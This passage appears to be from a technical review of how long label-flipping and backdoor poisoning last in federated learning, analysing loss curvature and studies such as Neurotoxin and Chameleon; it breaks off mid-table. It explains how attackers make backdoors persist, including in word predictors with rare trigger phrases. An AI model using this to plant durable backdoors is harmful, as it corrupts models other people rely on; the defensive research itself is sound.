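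The learning rate matters as much as the curvature, because only their product enters the recursion. Many experiments lower the learning rate during training. If it falls by 0.1% every round, even unlimited training does only as much as 1,000 rounds at the starting rate, and 61% of the effect in the direction with curvature 0.001 would remain. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) reports a similar effect in ordinary training. The traces of particular examples that privacy attacks could detect in image classifiers faded more slowly if the model had seen those examples just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate.

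### What makes a direction flat

In a model with two classes, the curvature has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to one of the classes for an honest example, and let *r* be the amount by which the difference between the two scores changes when the parameters move one unit in the chosen direction. If the scores change in proportion to the parameters, the curvature for that example is

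$$h = r^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

The honest loss averages this over all honest examples. A direction can therefore be flat either because moving along it barely changes the scores of honest inputs, or because the model is already so confident about them that *p* is close to 0 or 1.

The two-number model of cars and birds is an extreme case of the first reason. Its parameter *b* affects only cars with the trigger. Honest clients have no such cars, so *r* is zero and their loss is flat along *b*. In a real network, triggers and ordinary inputs share many parameters, so *r* is unlikely to be exactly zero. But the curvature depends on the square of *r*, so a direction that changes honest scores a thirtieth as much has only about a thousandth of the curvature. The two directions in the worked example differ by this much.

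In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had 4,810 parameters, few enough for them to calculate how any small change to the starting parameters would alter the final ones. Training left the change almost the same in about 3,000 directions, shrank it in about 750 and magnified it in about 500.

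Changes in the untouched directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test digits, but they affected its predictions for images of random noise about as much as changes in the other directions did. A backdoor would need this property because it has to alter the output for unusual inputs without altering it for ordinary ones.

Belrose and Scherlis also found that the untouched directions stayed much the same when they shuffled the training labels, but nearly all disappeared when they replaced the training images with noise. These directions therefore depend mainly on the training inputs and much less on the labels. The experiments had no clients or attackers, and the researchers changed the parameters before training instead of near its end. The results support the general idea that training can leave some parameter changes in place, but they do not test whether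 a poisoned update would persist.

### Where the approximation fails

The recursion replaces the difference between two gradients with curvature times distance. This approximation works only if the curvature stays about the same between the clean model and the attacked one. Belrose and Scherlis found that it held very well in a typical direction that training left untouched, for changes of every size they tried, from 0.001 to 1,000. In the direction that training magnified most, it broke down for changes between 0.1 and 1.

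A successful label flip can break it too. In the two-number model, suppose the clean model has *a* = −4 and the attacked one has *a* = 6, so the attacked model gives plain cars a 99.75% probability of being birds. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0025. With this curvature and the same training settings, the recursion predicts that the model will keep classifying cars as birds for more than 700 rounds, but it actually stops after 14. The honest loss at *a* = 6 is almost a straight line, so it has little curvature, but it is very steep, so every honest car pushes *a* down with nearly full force. The clean model, at *a* = −4, gets almost no push, so the gap closes quickly. The full recursion, which measures the curvature again at every step, removes most of the error. It predicts that 50% of the effect will be left after those 14 rounds, and the correct figure is 41%.

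Low curvature just after an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will last. An attack can also last despite high curvature, because the honest loss can have more than one minimum. For example, the loss (*w*² − 1)²/4, with a single parameter *w*, has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, each with a curvature of 2. If an attack moves the model from −1 to 0.2, honest training carries it on to 1. The attack's effect on *w* grows from 1.2 to 2 and stays there permanently.

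*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* gives an example with *k*-means, a method that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups. The data had three clusters, but the method could form only two groups, so it had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single unusual point in the initial data determined which neighbour, and adding more data never reversed the choice. The researchers could tell from the final grouping, with 97% accuracy, whether that point had been present.

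Something similar may have happened in the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where the backdoor's success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. They suggest, but did not test, that honest training first moved the model away from the attacker's solution and later settled on another solution that also contained the backdoor. Shrinkage at a fixed rate, as in the table above, could not produce such a recovery.

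Sun and colleagues also assume that δ determines whether the attack works, and that changes in the rest of the model matter little by comparison. In the two-number model, honest training never changes *b* = 8, so the residual effect stays at 100%. But honest cars keep pushing *a* down, more and more slowly. Once *a* falls below −8, the trigger can no longer change the answer, so the backdoor stops working even though all of its parameter change remains. With 50 steps per round at a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 5,900 rounds.

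### Which clients take part

The server averages the models of the clients in each round, which slows the removal of an effect that only a few clients can correct. Suppose that only one client in 1,000 has data that give the loss any curvature in the attack's direction, that this curvature is 1, and that the server draws ten clients per round. That client is drawn about once in 100 rounds. Each time, it removes 40% of the effect from its own copy of the model, but its copy is a tenth of the average, so the global model loses only 4%. Half of the effect remains after about 1,700 rounds. If all 1,000 clients had a curvature of 0.001, which gives the same average curvature, half would remain after about 1,400 rounds.

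More local training would not help that one client much, because even if it removed the effect completely from its own copy of the model, the global model would lose only a tenth of the effect. Non-IID data make this situation more common. Sun and colleagues point out that clients with only a few classes train only some of the parameters, which leaves each client's loss flat in more directions.

### The authors' own check

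Sun and colleagues tested their condition on Fashion-MNIST, with five malicious clients among 100. In ten of the rounds, all five malicious clients took part alongside five honest ones and trained the model to give chosen images false labels. To estimate δ, the researchers trained the malicious clients twice in each of these rounds, once honestly and once to carry out the attack. They then multiplied δ by the honest clients' Hessians in the following round.

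After the first attack, in round 5, the measured curvature was 3.56, and the attack faded quickly. After the other nine, it was between 0.00 and 0.07, and those attacks kept working until the next one began. In another version of the experiment, the malicious clients deliberately kept the curvature small. This lowered it in rounds 5, 60 and 67, and the attacks in those rounds lasted longer. Because the experimenters changed the curvature themselves, comparing the two versions gives better evidence that low curvature makes attacks last than comparing the original ten attacks with each other.

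The check is too coarse to show that the curvature was zero. The longest gap between attacks was 16 rounds, or about 300 local steps at a learning rate of 0.01. After that many steps, 74% of the effect would remain even in a direction with a curvature of 0.1. The check also didn't compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. Most directions in a network may be nearly flat, in which case almost any change would have given a number close to zero. The one attack that faded was also the earliest, made when the whole model was still changing fast.

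An attack's effect can last even if some clients' losses have nonzero curvature. The curvature may be small, one client's positive curvature may offset another's negative curvature, or the attack may have pushed the model into a different valley of the loss.

### A test with different training settings

The recursion also predicts that increasing either the learning rate or the number of local steps in honest training tenfold would shorten an attack's lifespan by about 90%, because training would remove the effect ten times as fast.

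In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. They ran four published backdoor attacks for 200 rounds each, followed by 4,000 rounds of honest training, and varied the honest clients' settings one at a time. For each value, they found each attack's longest lifespan across the attacker settings they tried. The table compares what follows from the recursion (middle column) with the range of their results over the four attacks (last column).

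| Change in honest training | Predicted fall in lifespan | Measured fall in the longest lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 90% | 87–100% |
| Local epochs from 2 to 20 | 90% | more than 91% |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 (four times as many steps) | 75% | more than 70% |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | about 50% | 47–85% |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | up to 90% | 62–100% |

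Momentum adds part of the previous steps to each new one. Over the roughly 16 local steps of a typical round here, raising momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 about doubles the distance a client's model moves.

The agreement is close, but part of it may be luck. A higher learning rate for honest clients also weakened the attacks while they were running, lowering their best success rates by 4 to 52 percentage points, so the backdoors began their decline from a lower level. Lachnit and Karame also suggest that higher learning rates help the model learn more general patterns, which would make backdoors harder to install. In their simple regression, all the honest clients' settings together explained only about 17% of the variation in backdoor lifespan.

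The most informative result is for weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. This adds the same small amount of curvature in every direction, including those that the honest data leave flat. The recursion therefore predicts that weight decay will make little difference over the 200 rounds of an attack but a large one over the thousands that follow. With weight decay, the best success rates during the attack fell by only 2 to 14 points, while the longest lifespans fell by 62% to 100%.

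### Forgetting and dilution

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe how a backdoor fades as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. The model trains on its main task in every round but on the backdoor only when the attacker takes part. Liu and colleagues give the same account and add that later honest updates "dilute" the backdoor. Strictly speaking, averaging dilutes a malicious update only in the round in which it arrives, as the earlier single-parameter example showed.

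Catastrophic forgetting describes the outcome but doesn't explain which backdoors fade first, or how fast. The curvature of the main task's loss explains both, because training on that task erases the backdoor's changes to the model's weights in directions where the loss curves.

One result from Bagdasaryan and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. They tried elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting that uses an estimate of curvature to identify a network's most important parameters and discourages changes to them. It should have steered the backdoor into flatter directions, but they saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the method scores each parameter separately, and a direction that combines several parameters can be flat even if the loss is not flat along any one of them.

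A model with two weights shows how honest training can leave part of an attacker's change in place. Suppose the honest loss is (*u* + *v*)²/2, which depends only on the sum of the weights. Each weight has a curvature of 1 on its own, but if one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the loss doesn't change. Suppose both weights start at 0 and an attacker raises *u* to 1. Honest training lowers both weights equally until they reach *u* = 0.5 and *v* = −0.5, where it stops because the loss is zero. Half of the attacker's change to *u* is therefore permanent, and *v* has also changed, although the attacker never altered it.

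### One weight and a few large gradients

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a single weight to explain why backdoors vanish. An attacker raises the weight and then leaves. Honest clients may happen to lower it in any later round. If the honest clients' solution uses that weight, each round is another chance to erase the backdoor, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive over time.

The one-weight argument and the recursion give different results when honest updates move a weight at random without systematically pushing it back. Suppose *b* starts at 8, the trigger works as long as *b* is above 4, and each round moves *b* up or down by 0.1 at random. The chance that the trigger has stopped working is about 2% after 400 rounds and 16% after 1,600. But the residual effect stays at exactly 8, because the same random moves would have happened to the clean model. The one-weight argument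 is therefore the better guide here to whether the attack still works. Zhang and colleagues also found that backdoors faded sooner when the server added random noise to the model. The recursion alone would not predict this, because such noise adds no curvature.

They also observed that honest gradients are sparse, with a few parameters accounting for most of the size of the honest clients' combined gradient. A backdoor confined to the remaining parameters lasted longer.

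Near the end of training, this is almost the same explanation as curvature. For a two-class model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is *p* minus the label. If the labels are as uncertain as the model's probabilities imply, the average squared gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the curvature. The parameters that get large gradients from honest data are then the ones in which the honest loss is curved. The two explanations differ for combinations of parameters, as in the example of *u* and *v*, and when the gradient is small only because the model has reached the bottom of a steep valley, to which a displaced model would return quickly.

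Zhang and colleagues also measured curvature, but of the attacker's loss on poisoned data, and found that it was lower for the longer-lasting backdoor. This is evidence only that the backdoor lasted because it could tolerate more movement in the parameters. Whether honest training also moved the parameters less depends on the curvature of the honest loss.

### Updates that cancel, and words that nobody types

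Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors injected into a word predictor in the first rounds of training soon disappeared, while those injected after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. They attribute this to the same cancellation that helps model replacement late in training. Early updates reflect patterns common to all clients and together overwrite the backdoor, but later ones mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and so tend to cancel out.

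However, the exact equation for one step shows that a large shared update leaves δ unchanged if it moves the clean and the attacked model equally. The update can still disable the backdoor by changing the rest of the network around it. Cancellation alone doesn't protect a backdoor either. At a steeply curved minimum of the loss, the honest updates cancel exactly, but if an attacker moves the model away from that minimum, every honest client pushes it back and the updates no longer cancel. So when an attack moves a fully trained model in a steeply curved direction, cancellation predicts that the backdoor will persist, while curvature predicts that honest training will remove it.

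The experiment can't be used to separate the two explanations, because curvature usually falls during training as well. As the model grows more confident about honest inputs, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks for most of them. Sun and colleagues' check shows the same pattern, with a large value in round 5 and values near zero later. A test that could separate the explanations would attack the same fully trained model in directions of high and low curvature, with equally strong backdoors.

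All the explanations imply that honest training can leave a backdoor in place when its trigger uses rare words. In the word predictor, 94% of the parameters belonged to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the model. As in the keyboard example, clients that never type a word do not update its embedding. For that embedding, the gradient and curvature on their data are both exactly zero, so their training does not counteract the poison. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give this as the reason the word backdoors, unlike the image backdoors, did not dip after the attack. A trigger phrase made of common words lacks this protection because honest clients do update the embeddings of those words.

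### Why label flips are easier to undo

A label flip has to change the model's answers on inputs that honest clients also hold, with the correct labels. It must therefore move the model in directions that strongly affect the scores of honest inputs, and the honest loss is either curved or steep in those directions. In the two-number model, honest training undid the flip in 14 rounds, while the backdoor lasted about 5,900 rounds under the same settings. These figures depend on the scale of a very simple model, but the contrast should hold more widely.

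Maini, Garg and colleagues found the same contrast in ordinary training in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022). They split a dataset in two and gave 10% of the examples in each half a random false label. They trained a classifier on the first half until it reproduced every label, true or false, and then trained it on only the second half. The model soon forgot the false labels from the first half. It forgot correctly labelled examples of rare kinds more slowly, and never forgot many of the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the speed of forgetting separated false labels from true ones with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

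A linear model can explain why honest training leaves some poison in place. Training on new examples changes the model's answer to an old example in proportion to how much the two overlap. A mislabelled picture of a common kind overlaps with many correctly labelled new ones, which push the model's answer back towards the correct label. A rare example overlaps with almost nothing in the new data. By the same reasoning, a false label on a rare kind of input should last much longer than one on a common kind, even though both are label flips.

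After very long training, the linear model forgets the rare examples too, even though nothing in the new data opposes them. The weights it learns from the new data keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, and their chance overlap with a rare example eventually outweighs what the model had learned about it. The backdoor in the two-number model ends in a similar way, when *a* outgrows *b*.

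These experiments are limited evidence about attacks. Maini and colleagues flipped scattered labels at random, so the model had to memorise each false label separately, whereas an attacker who relabels a whole class changes how the model treats everything in that class. They also warn that a large network trained with a very small learning rate can learn the second half without forgetting the first. A flip can therefore survive honest training that is short or uses a small learning rate, even when the honest data contradict it.

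Part of the poisoning's effect can stay in the model even after a flipped class regains its normal recall. In the example with two weights, honest training restored the sum but left *u* and *v* each half a unit from their clean values.

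## How long label flipping lasts after it stops

Honest clients usually hold correctly labelled examples of the class that an attacker relabels, so honest training should undo a label flip quickly. Tolpegin and colleagues tested this by limiting the attack to part of the training. As before, the data were IID and training ran for 200 rounds, with 5 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. Five of the 50 clients were malicious.

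### Attacks early and late in training

Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs in which malicious clients took part only before round 75 with runs in which they took part only from round 75 on. They chose this round because accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST was improving more slowly by then.

In the early attack, recall for the source class fell while the malicious clients were active. It recovered soon after they left and ended at roughly the level of a model trained without an attack. In rare cases on CIFAR-10, the model needed another 50 to 100 rounds to converge to that level.

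The early attack alone doesn't show that correct labels caused the recovery, because a model that is still learning changes a great deal in every round and might have overwritten the poison anyway. The late attack is more informative because the models had nearly converged when it began. Recall then dropped by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the number of malicious clients selected increased by three or four from one round to the next, and rose by similar amounts when the number decreased by three or four. Changes of three or four would be very rare with five malicious clients in 50, so these results probably come from related runs in which the server was more likely to pick malicious clients.

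The gradient formula for false labels helps explain why recall rises as fast as it falls. Suppose the model gives dogs a 0.95 probability of being dogs, and four of the five clients in a round have relabelled their dogs as cats. At the first step, each false label pushes the dog score down by 0.95 and each true label pushes it up by 0.05, so the average push is 0.75 downwards. If the probability is 0.2 when the round ends and the server then draws five honest clients, their labels push the dog score up by 0.8.

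### The last round before release

Tolpegin and colleagues also compared the final models from runs with and without a malicious client in the last round. The table gives the source-class recall.

| Source → target | Malicious client in last round | None in last round | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.90% | 82.45% | 8.55 |
| Automobile → truck | 77.30% | 89.40% | 12.10 |
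| Dog → cat | 57.50% | 73.10% | 15.60 |
| Trouser → dress | 84.32% | 96.25% | 11.93 |
| Coat → shirt | 51.50% | 89.60% | 38.10 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.80% | 73.15% | 23.35 |

The average difference was 12.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 on Fashion-MNIST. One malicious client was usually enough to cause it. With five malicious clients among 50, about 42% of final rounds include at least one, and five-sixths of those rounds include exactly one.

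When every client in the last round was honest, recall was back to normal, at 73.1% for dogs and 89.6% for coats, compared with about 69% and 87% in training without an attack. By the same calculation, about 42% of these runs had a malicious client in the second-to-last round, so one honest round must often have been enough for most of the recovery.

However, Tolpegin and colleagues continued their late attack to the end of training, so they never tested what happens when poisoning of a nearly converged model stops for good. The honest rounds during that attack came in stretches of only two or three on average. The only evidence about longer stretches comes from the early attack.

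### False labels that stayed

Sun and colleagues reported that false labels kept their effect in later rounds even without new attacks. Their attackers shared a small set of falsely labeled images and tried to make the model give those labels to those particular images, rather than relabeling a whole class. The images came from the same distribution as everyone else's, but no honest client held them. Malicious clients also trained on ordinary data to keep the model accurate. The researchers called this model poisoning because the attackers controlled the balance between mislabeling the chosen images and keeping the model accurate.

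Sun and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In their first experiments, they varied the number of malicious clients in an attack round from one to five. As a defence, the server replaced the ordinary average of each parameter with either the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. Both defences became much less effective when five of the ten clients were malicious, and the model then continued to assign the false labels in the following rounds.

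The runs without a defence, in which the researchers also measured curvature, are more useful for measuring persistence under FedAvg. Only the first attack's effect faded quickly in these runs. The effects of the next eight each lasted until the following attack, 5 to 15 honest rounds later. These are minimum lifespans, because each new attack ended the measurement of the previous one. They are also not independent, because the attackers reused the same images and most attacks started from a model still affected by the previous one.

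In further runs with the two defences, how long the effect lasted depended on the number of falsely labelled images. With one image, the model still had more than 50% confidence in the false label ten rounds after the attack, even when the trimmed mean left out 80% of the values. With ten images, the effect lasted five to eight rounds on IID data. These durations may not apply to FedAvg. A median can weaken an attack while it is happening, but it can also discard a later correction if only a few honest clients make it.

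For ten images, Sun and colleagues counted the attack as over once the share that the model still gave the false label fell below its error rate on ordinary images. With an error rate of 10%, none of the ten images could still get the false label, but with 40%, three could. A less accurate model can therefore appear to recover sooner.

### Why the results differ

The difference probably comes mainly from the data that honest clients hold. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, each client had about 100 dog pictures, so a round with five honest clients included about 500 correctly labelled ones. A model that mistakes dogs in general for cats gets most of those pictures wrong, and training on them corrects it. To keep a false label on one picture, the model only has to memorise that picture. Honest training on other pictures of the same class may barely affect this memory if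 the weight changes that store it have little effect on the honest clients' loss.

The attacks by Sun and colleagues were also stronger. Half of the clients in an attack round were malicious, compared with an average of one in ten in the earlier study's default setting. But strength is unlikely to be the main reason, because in the earlier study recall rebounded sharply even after rounds with several malicious clients among the five. Sun and colleagues also found that the effect of ten false labels faded sooner than that of one, although the attackers made up the same share of the clients. They suggest that the effect of ten false labels takes up more of the model's parameters, which makes it harder to avoid the ones that honest training changes.

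Slower training by honest clients could account for part of the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, each client in Sun and colleagues' study made one pass per round over about 600 images, taking 19 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Each client in Tolpegin and colleagues' study also made one pass, over 1,000 or 1,200 images, but they do not report the learning rate or batch size. Testing both attacks in the same system would show how much these settings matter.

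The two studies also tested on different images. Tolpegin and colleagues used 1,000 new images of the source class, while Sun and colleagues used the images that the attackers had trained on. Five malicious clients with 100 dog images each would have relabelled about 500. The model could have regained its normal recall on new dog images and still classified some of the relabelled ones as cats, so both findings could be true of the same model.

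The difference in lifespan is also smaller than it first appears. The longest gap between attacks in the undefended runs had only 15 honest rounds, so nobody knows how much longer the false labels would have lasted. The rare delays on CIFAR-10 were 50 to 100 rounds, longer than any of these gaps.

### Tests since 2025

Few researchers have tracked how a model performs after label flipping stops. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained eight kinds of model on handwritten digits for only ten rounds. A quarter of the clients made untargeted flips, raising every label by one. They attacked in all ten rounds, only the middle three, or only the last three. The table gives the overall accuracy of four of the models.

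| Model | No attack | All ten rounds | Middle three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.5% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 75.6% |
| Logistic regression | 86.8% | 61.9% | 85.3% | 74.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 85.3% | 79.8% | 84.4% | 74.0% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 77.7% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 65.7% |

After the attack in the middle rounds, the convolutional network recovered to within 0.6 points of its unpoisoned accuracy in three or four honest rounds. An attack in the last three rounds lowered its accuracy by 18.9 points. Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that models can recover from attacks earlier in training.

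The random forest did not recover, perhaps because the server kept the trees from every round instead of averaging parameters. Later trees could outvote the poisoned ones but not change them. The XGBoost model nearly recovered, even though the server kept all its trees too. In XGBoost, new trees are trained to correct the errors of earlier ones, which may have helped.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance, because Mapakshi and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. The forest did worse when the attack covered three rounds than when it covered all ten. Their support vector classifier ended with exactly its unpoisoned accuracy after each of three different attacks in the middle rounds. Its clients probably refitted it from scratch in every round, in which case the effects of an attack could not have lasted.

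Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) also varied the timing of the attack in *AntiFLipper*, but to test a defence. In each experiment, 40% of the clients swapped labels in pairs, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. These clients either began halfway through training or attacked once every 15 rounds. With the defence on, accuracy was about 97% on handwritten digits and 71% to 73% on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not run the same attacks without the defence, so the honest rounds between attacks could have been enough to keep accuracy high. They also do not report how accuracy changed after each attack.

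The evidence of recovery from whole-class flips comes mainly from two studies. One used 125 honest rounds on two small image datasets, and the other used three or four honest rounds on a third.

### When few honest clients hold the source class

Every honest client in the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues had examples of the source class. With non-IID data, only a few honest clients might have them. The researchers left this case to future work, and later studies have not covered it.

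Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, had 5 of 20 clients relabel handwritten 5s as 8s. They tested four aggregation rules designed to limit the effect of bad updates. With IID data, the models recognised 53% to 60% of the 5s. When 90% of each client's data came from a limited set of digits, they recognised at most 2%. Under two of the rules, the model also recognised no 8s or 9s, which nobody had relabelled. Without an unattacked run on the same uneven data, it is unclear how much of the loss on the 5s came from the attack. Li and colleagues say that accuracy quickly returns to normal once malicious clients are absent, but they cite earlier work for this and did not stop the attack in their own experiments.

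In the sketch experiments by Perifanis and Pavlidis, a minority of correct labels limited the effect of a label flip, but the attack ran until the end of training. The results therefore don't show how quickly those labels would reverse the effect if the attack stopped.

Only Sun and colleagues compared how long the effects lasted on IID and non-IID data. In their non-IID version, each client had two blocks of images, usually from two classes. The effect of ten falsely labelled images lasted one or two rounds longer on non-IID data in seven of eight comparisons, and more than two rounds longer in the other. But even with this split, about 20 of the 100 clients held any given class, and about 90% of honest rounds would include at least one of those clients.

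A class that only one honest client holds could take far longer to recover. Fung and colleagues tested a class like this, but their attackers stayed throughout training. Suppose the server draws ten of 100 clients each round and weights them equally. Even if the one client with correct examples completely removed the attack's effect from its own copy of the model whenever it took part, half of the parameter change would remain in the global model after about 66 rounds.

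## How long backdoors last after the attacker leaves

In published experiments, some backdoors fade within a dozen rounds after the attacker leaves, while others keep working for more than 1,000. Part of this range is due to the backdoors themselves, but much of it comes from differences in attack length, data and the amount of honest training per round.

### Common and rare triggers

In 2018 experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one client replaced the global model on an undefended server by sending a single enlarged update, and 95 rounds of honest training followed. In the word-prediction task, backdoors faded sooner if the trigger was a common phrase or if the word the attacker chose to complete it was relatively rare. One of the weaker backdoors, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked for more than 20 rounds, although the paper does not define the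 threshold for "working".

They attribute the first effect to honest clients' use of common phrases. A rare last word requires a larger change to the model. For the trigger "pasta from Astoria is", the update that produced "palatable" was 2.4 times as large as the one that produced "amazing", which is about a thousand times as common.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022, also on Reddit text, with 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One malicious client took part in each of 80 consecutive rounds. The server used norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit. An ordinary backdoor triggered by phrases about people's nationality had a lifespan of 44 rounds at the 50% threshold, compared with 78 for phrases about skin colour and 124 for phrases about roads in particular places. Words about people are very common in the data, while a phrase such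 as "roads in Athens" is rare. The outputs the attacker chose also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

Shortening the skin-colour trigger from three words to two reduced the backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 54, and using a single word reduced it to 32. A single common word appears in many more sentences from honest clients. It also makes the attacker's task harder, because the model has to produce the missing words.

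### Early and late attacks

When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested one backdoor phrase, "pasta from Astoria is delicious", in a word predictor, backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. They describe round 1,000 as 90% of the way through training, but they also report training for 10,000 rounds in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the model had nearly converged by round 1,000 or had completed only a tenth of its training.

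Liu and colleagues compared attacks made before an image model converged with attacks made after. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, backdoors planted before convergence had lower success rates both right after the attack and in later rounds. Because they started weaker, the comparison does not show that they also faded faster.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 image experiments, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then partly recovered. They attribute the drop to the attacker's smaller learning rate, which produced a backdoored model very close to the global one. Most of the models around the backdoored model had no backdoor, so honest clients, which took larger steps, quickly moved away from it.

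In the image task, the server's learning rate was so low that the 95 honest rounds moved the model only about as far as nine or ten rounds of plain FedAvg would have. In the word-prediction task, the server's rule was almost the same as plain averaging, so the persistence of the word backdoors is the stronger result.

### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

Neurotoxin, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, confines a backdoor to parameters that honest clients rarely change. To choose them, the attacker looks at the global model's latest update and avoids the parameters that changed most.

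In the best-known result for the Neurotoxin attack, one malicious client took part in each of 40 consecutive rounds on the Reddit task, with norm clipping. Its 40 updates made up about 0.2% of the roughly 22,000 that the server received during training. For the nationality trigger, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% 11 rounds after the attacker left and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

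The table compares lifespans after attacks of 40 and 100 rounds, with the same number of clients, threshold and defence.

| Trigger | Ordinary, 40 rounds | Neurotoxin, 40 rounds | Ordinary, 100 rounds | Neurotoxin, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 11 | 67 | 55 | 235 |
| Skin colour | 17 | 70 | 108 | 173 |
| Roads in certain places | 18 | 54 | 159 | 173 |

After 40 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin backdoors lasted three to six times as long as ordinary ones. After 100 rounds, they lasted only about 60% longer with the skin-colour trigger and 9% longer with the road trigger. Extending the attack from 40 to 100 rounds made the ordinary backdoor last five to nine times as long. For two of the three triggers, this was a bigger gain than Neurotoxin gave.

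The ordinary backdoor had already reached 100% success on every trigger within 40 rounds, so the further poisoning must have strengthened it in a way the success rate could not measure. However, when the malicious client took part only in every other round, spreading its 40 updates over 80 rounds, the skin-colour backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11, and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 51. Honest training presumably removed some of the backdoor between the malicious updates.

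Avoiding too many of the honest clients' parameters also shortened the backdoor's life. When Neurotoxin had to avoid nearly half of all parameters, the backdoor lasted at most 16 rounds, compared with 44 to 124 for the ordinary backdoor after an attack of the same length. The backdoor apparently depends on some of the parameters that the main task also uses.

Later tests of Neurotoxin on images gave mixed results. In 2023, Dai and Li trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with 100 clients, ten per round, and norm clipping. For 150 rounds, one malicious client per round labelled bicycles on a black background as castles. The Neurotoxin backdoor then lasted 112 rounds, and the ordinary backdoor lasted 133. With two other triggers, Neurotoxin lasted about 1.5 times as long as the ordinary attack. Neurotoxin's large gain on Reddit text is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on images.

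### The effect of honest clients' other images

Honest clients' data can affect how long a backdoor lasts, even if none of their images contain the trigger. Dai and Li tested this on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds. After the attacker replaced the global model in round 3,000, the researchers removed certain classes from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing other classes made little difference.

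Dai and Li attribute the result to features that images share. A car in front of a striped wall still looks like a car, so training on ordinary cars conflicts with the false label. Training on birds strengthens the features the network associates with the target class, and the backdoored model uses some of those features for cars in front of striped walls.

But the result could also have a simpler cause. A network that sees no cars for hundreds of rounds tends to stop predicting "car" even without an attack, so it might misclassify cars in front of striped walls. Without birds, it would tend to stop predicting "bird", and the backdoor's success rate would fall. Repeating the experiment without an attack would help to separate the two explanations, as would removing only some of the cars or birds, because the model could then still recognise both classes.

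Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that correctly labelled examples help remove a backdoor. They used 1,000 clients, with ten training in each round, and applied norm clipping. The attack mislabelled images of one class without adding a trigger. The ordinary version had a lifespan of 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 attack was shorter (200 rounds against 250). If the 50,000 training images were divided evenly, the ten clients in a round would hold about 50 images of the attacked class on CIFAR-10 but only about five on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the slower fading to each honest client having fewer relevant images.

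Dai and Li's attack, Chameleon, uses these relationships between images. The malicious client trains its network so that the internal features of triggered cars resemble those of birds and differ from those of ordinary cars. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients per round and used norm clipping, and one malicious client took part in each of 230 rounds. At the 50% threshold, the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds with Chameleon and 283 with the best of three other attacks. The backdoor for cars with racing stripes lasted 264 and 70 rounds, respectively.

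The striped walls looked much alike, while the racing stripes varied in position and colour. Dai and Li suggest that this is why the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer under both methods. Their tests with pixel patterns are consistent with this, since a fixed pattern outlasted patterns whose pixels moved from one image to the next.

Chameleon's advantage over Neurotoxin depended on how the researchers divided the data. In the CIFAR-100 bicycle experiment, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 661 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 112 with the default split. With a more uneven split, they lasted 261 and 230 rounds, and with the most uneven split, 393 and 214. The advantage therefore did not steadily grow or shrink as the split became more uneven.

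When the researchers repeated these tests with FedProx, the backdoor lasted longer than under FedAvg in five of six comparisons. With the default split, Chameleon's lifespan rose from 661 rounds to 1,522. The theory of persistence predicts this if FedProx makes honest clients move the model less in each round. However, FedProx also restrained the malicious clients if they followed the same rule.

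### Triggers in several pieces

In 2024, Liu and colleagues extended the split-trigger attack by dividing a pixel pattern into four pieces and giving each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three. The 14 possible combinations required 14 clients, each of which submitted one enlarged update. The original attack used four clients with one piece each. Both attacks took place after the model had converged, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round and no defence. The table gives the success rate 120 rounds after the attack.

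| Dataset | 14 combinations | Four separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
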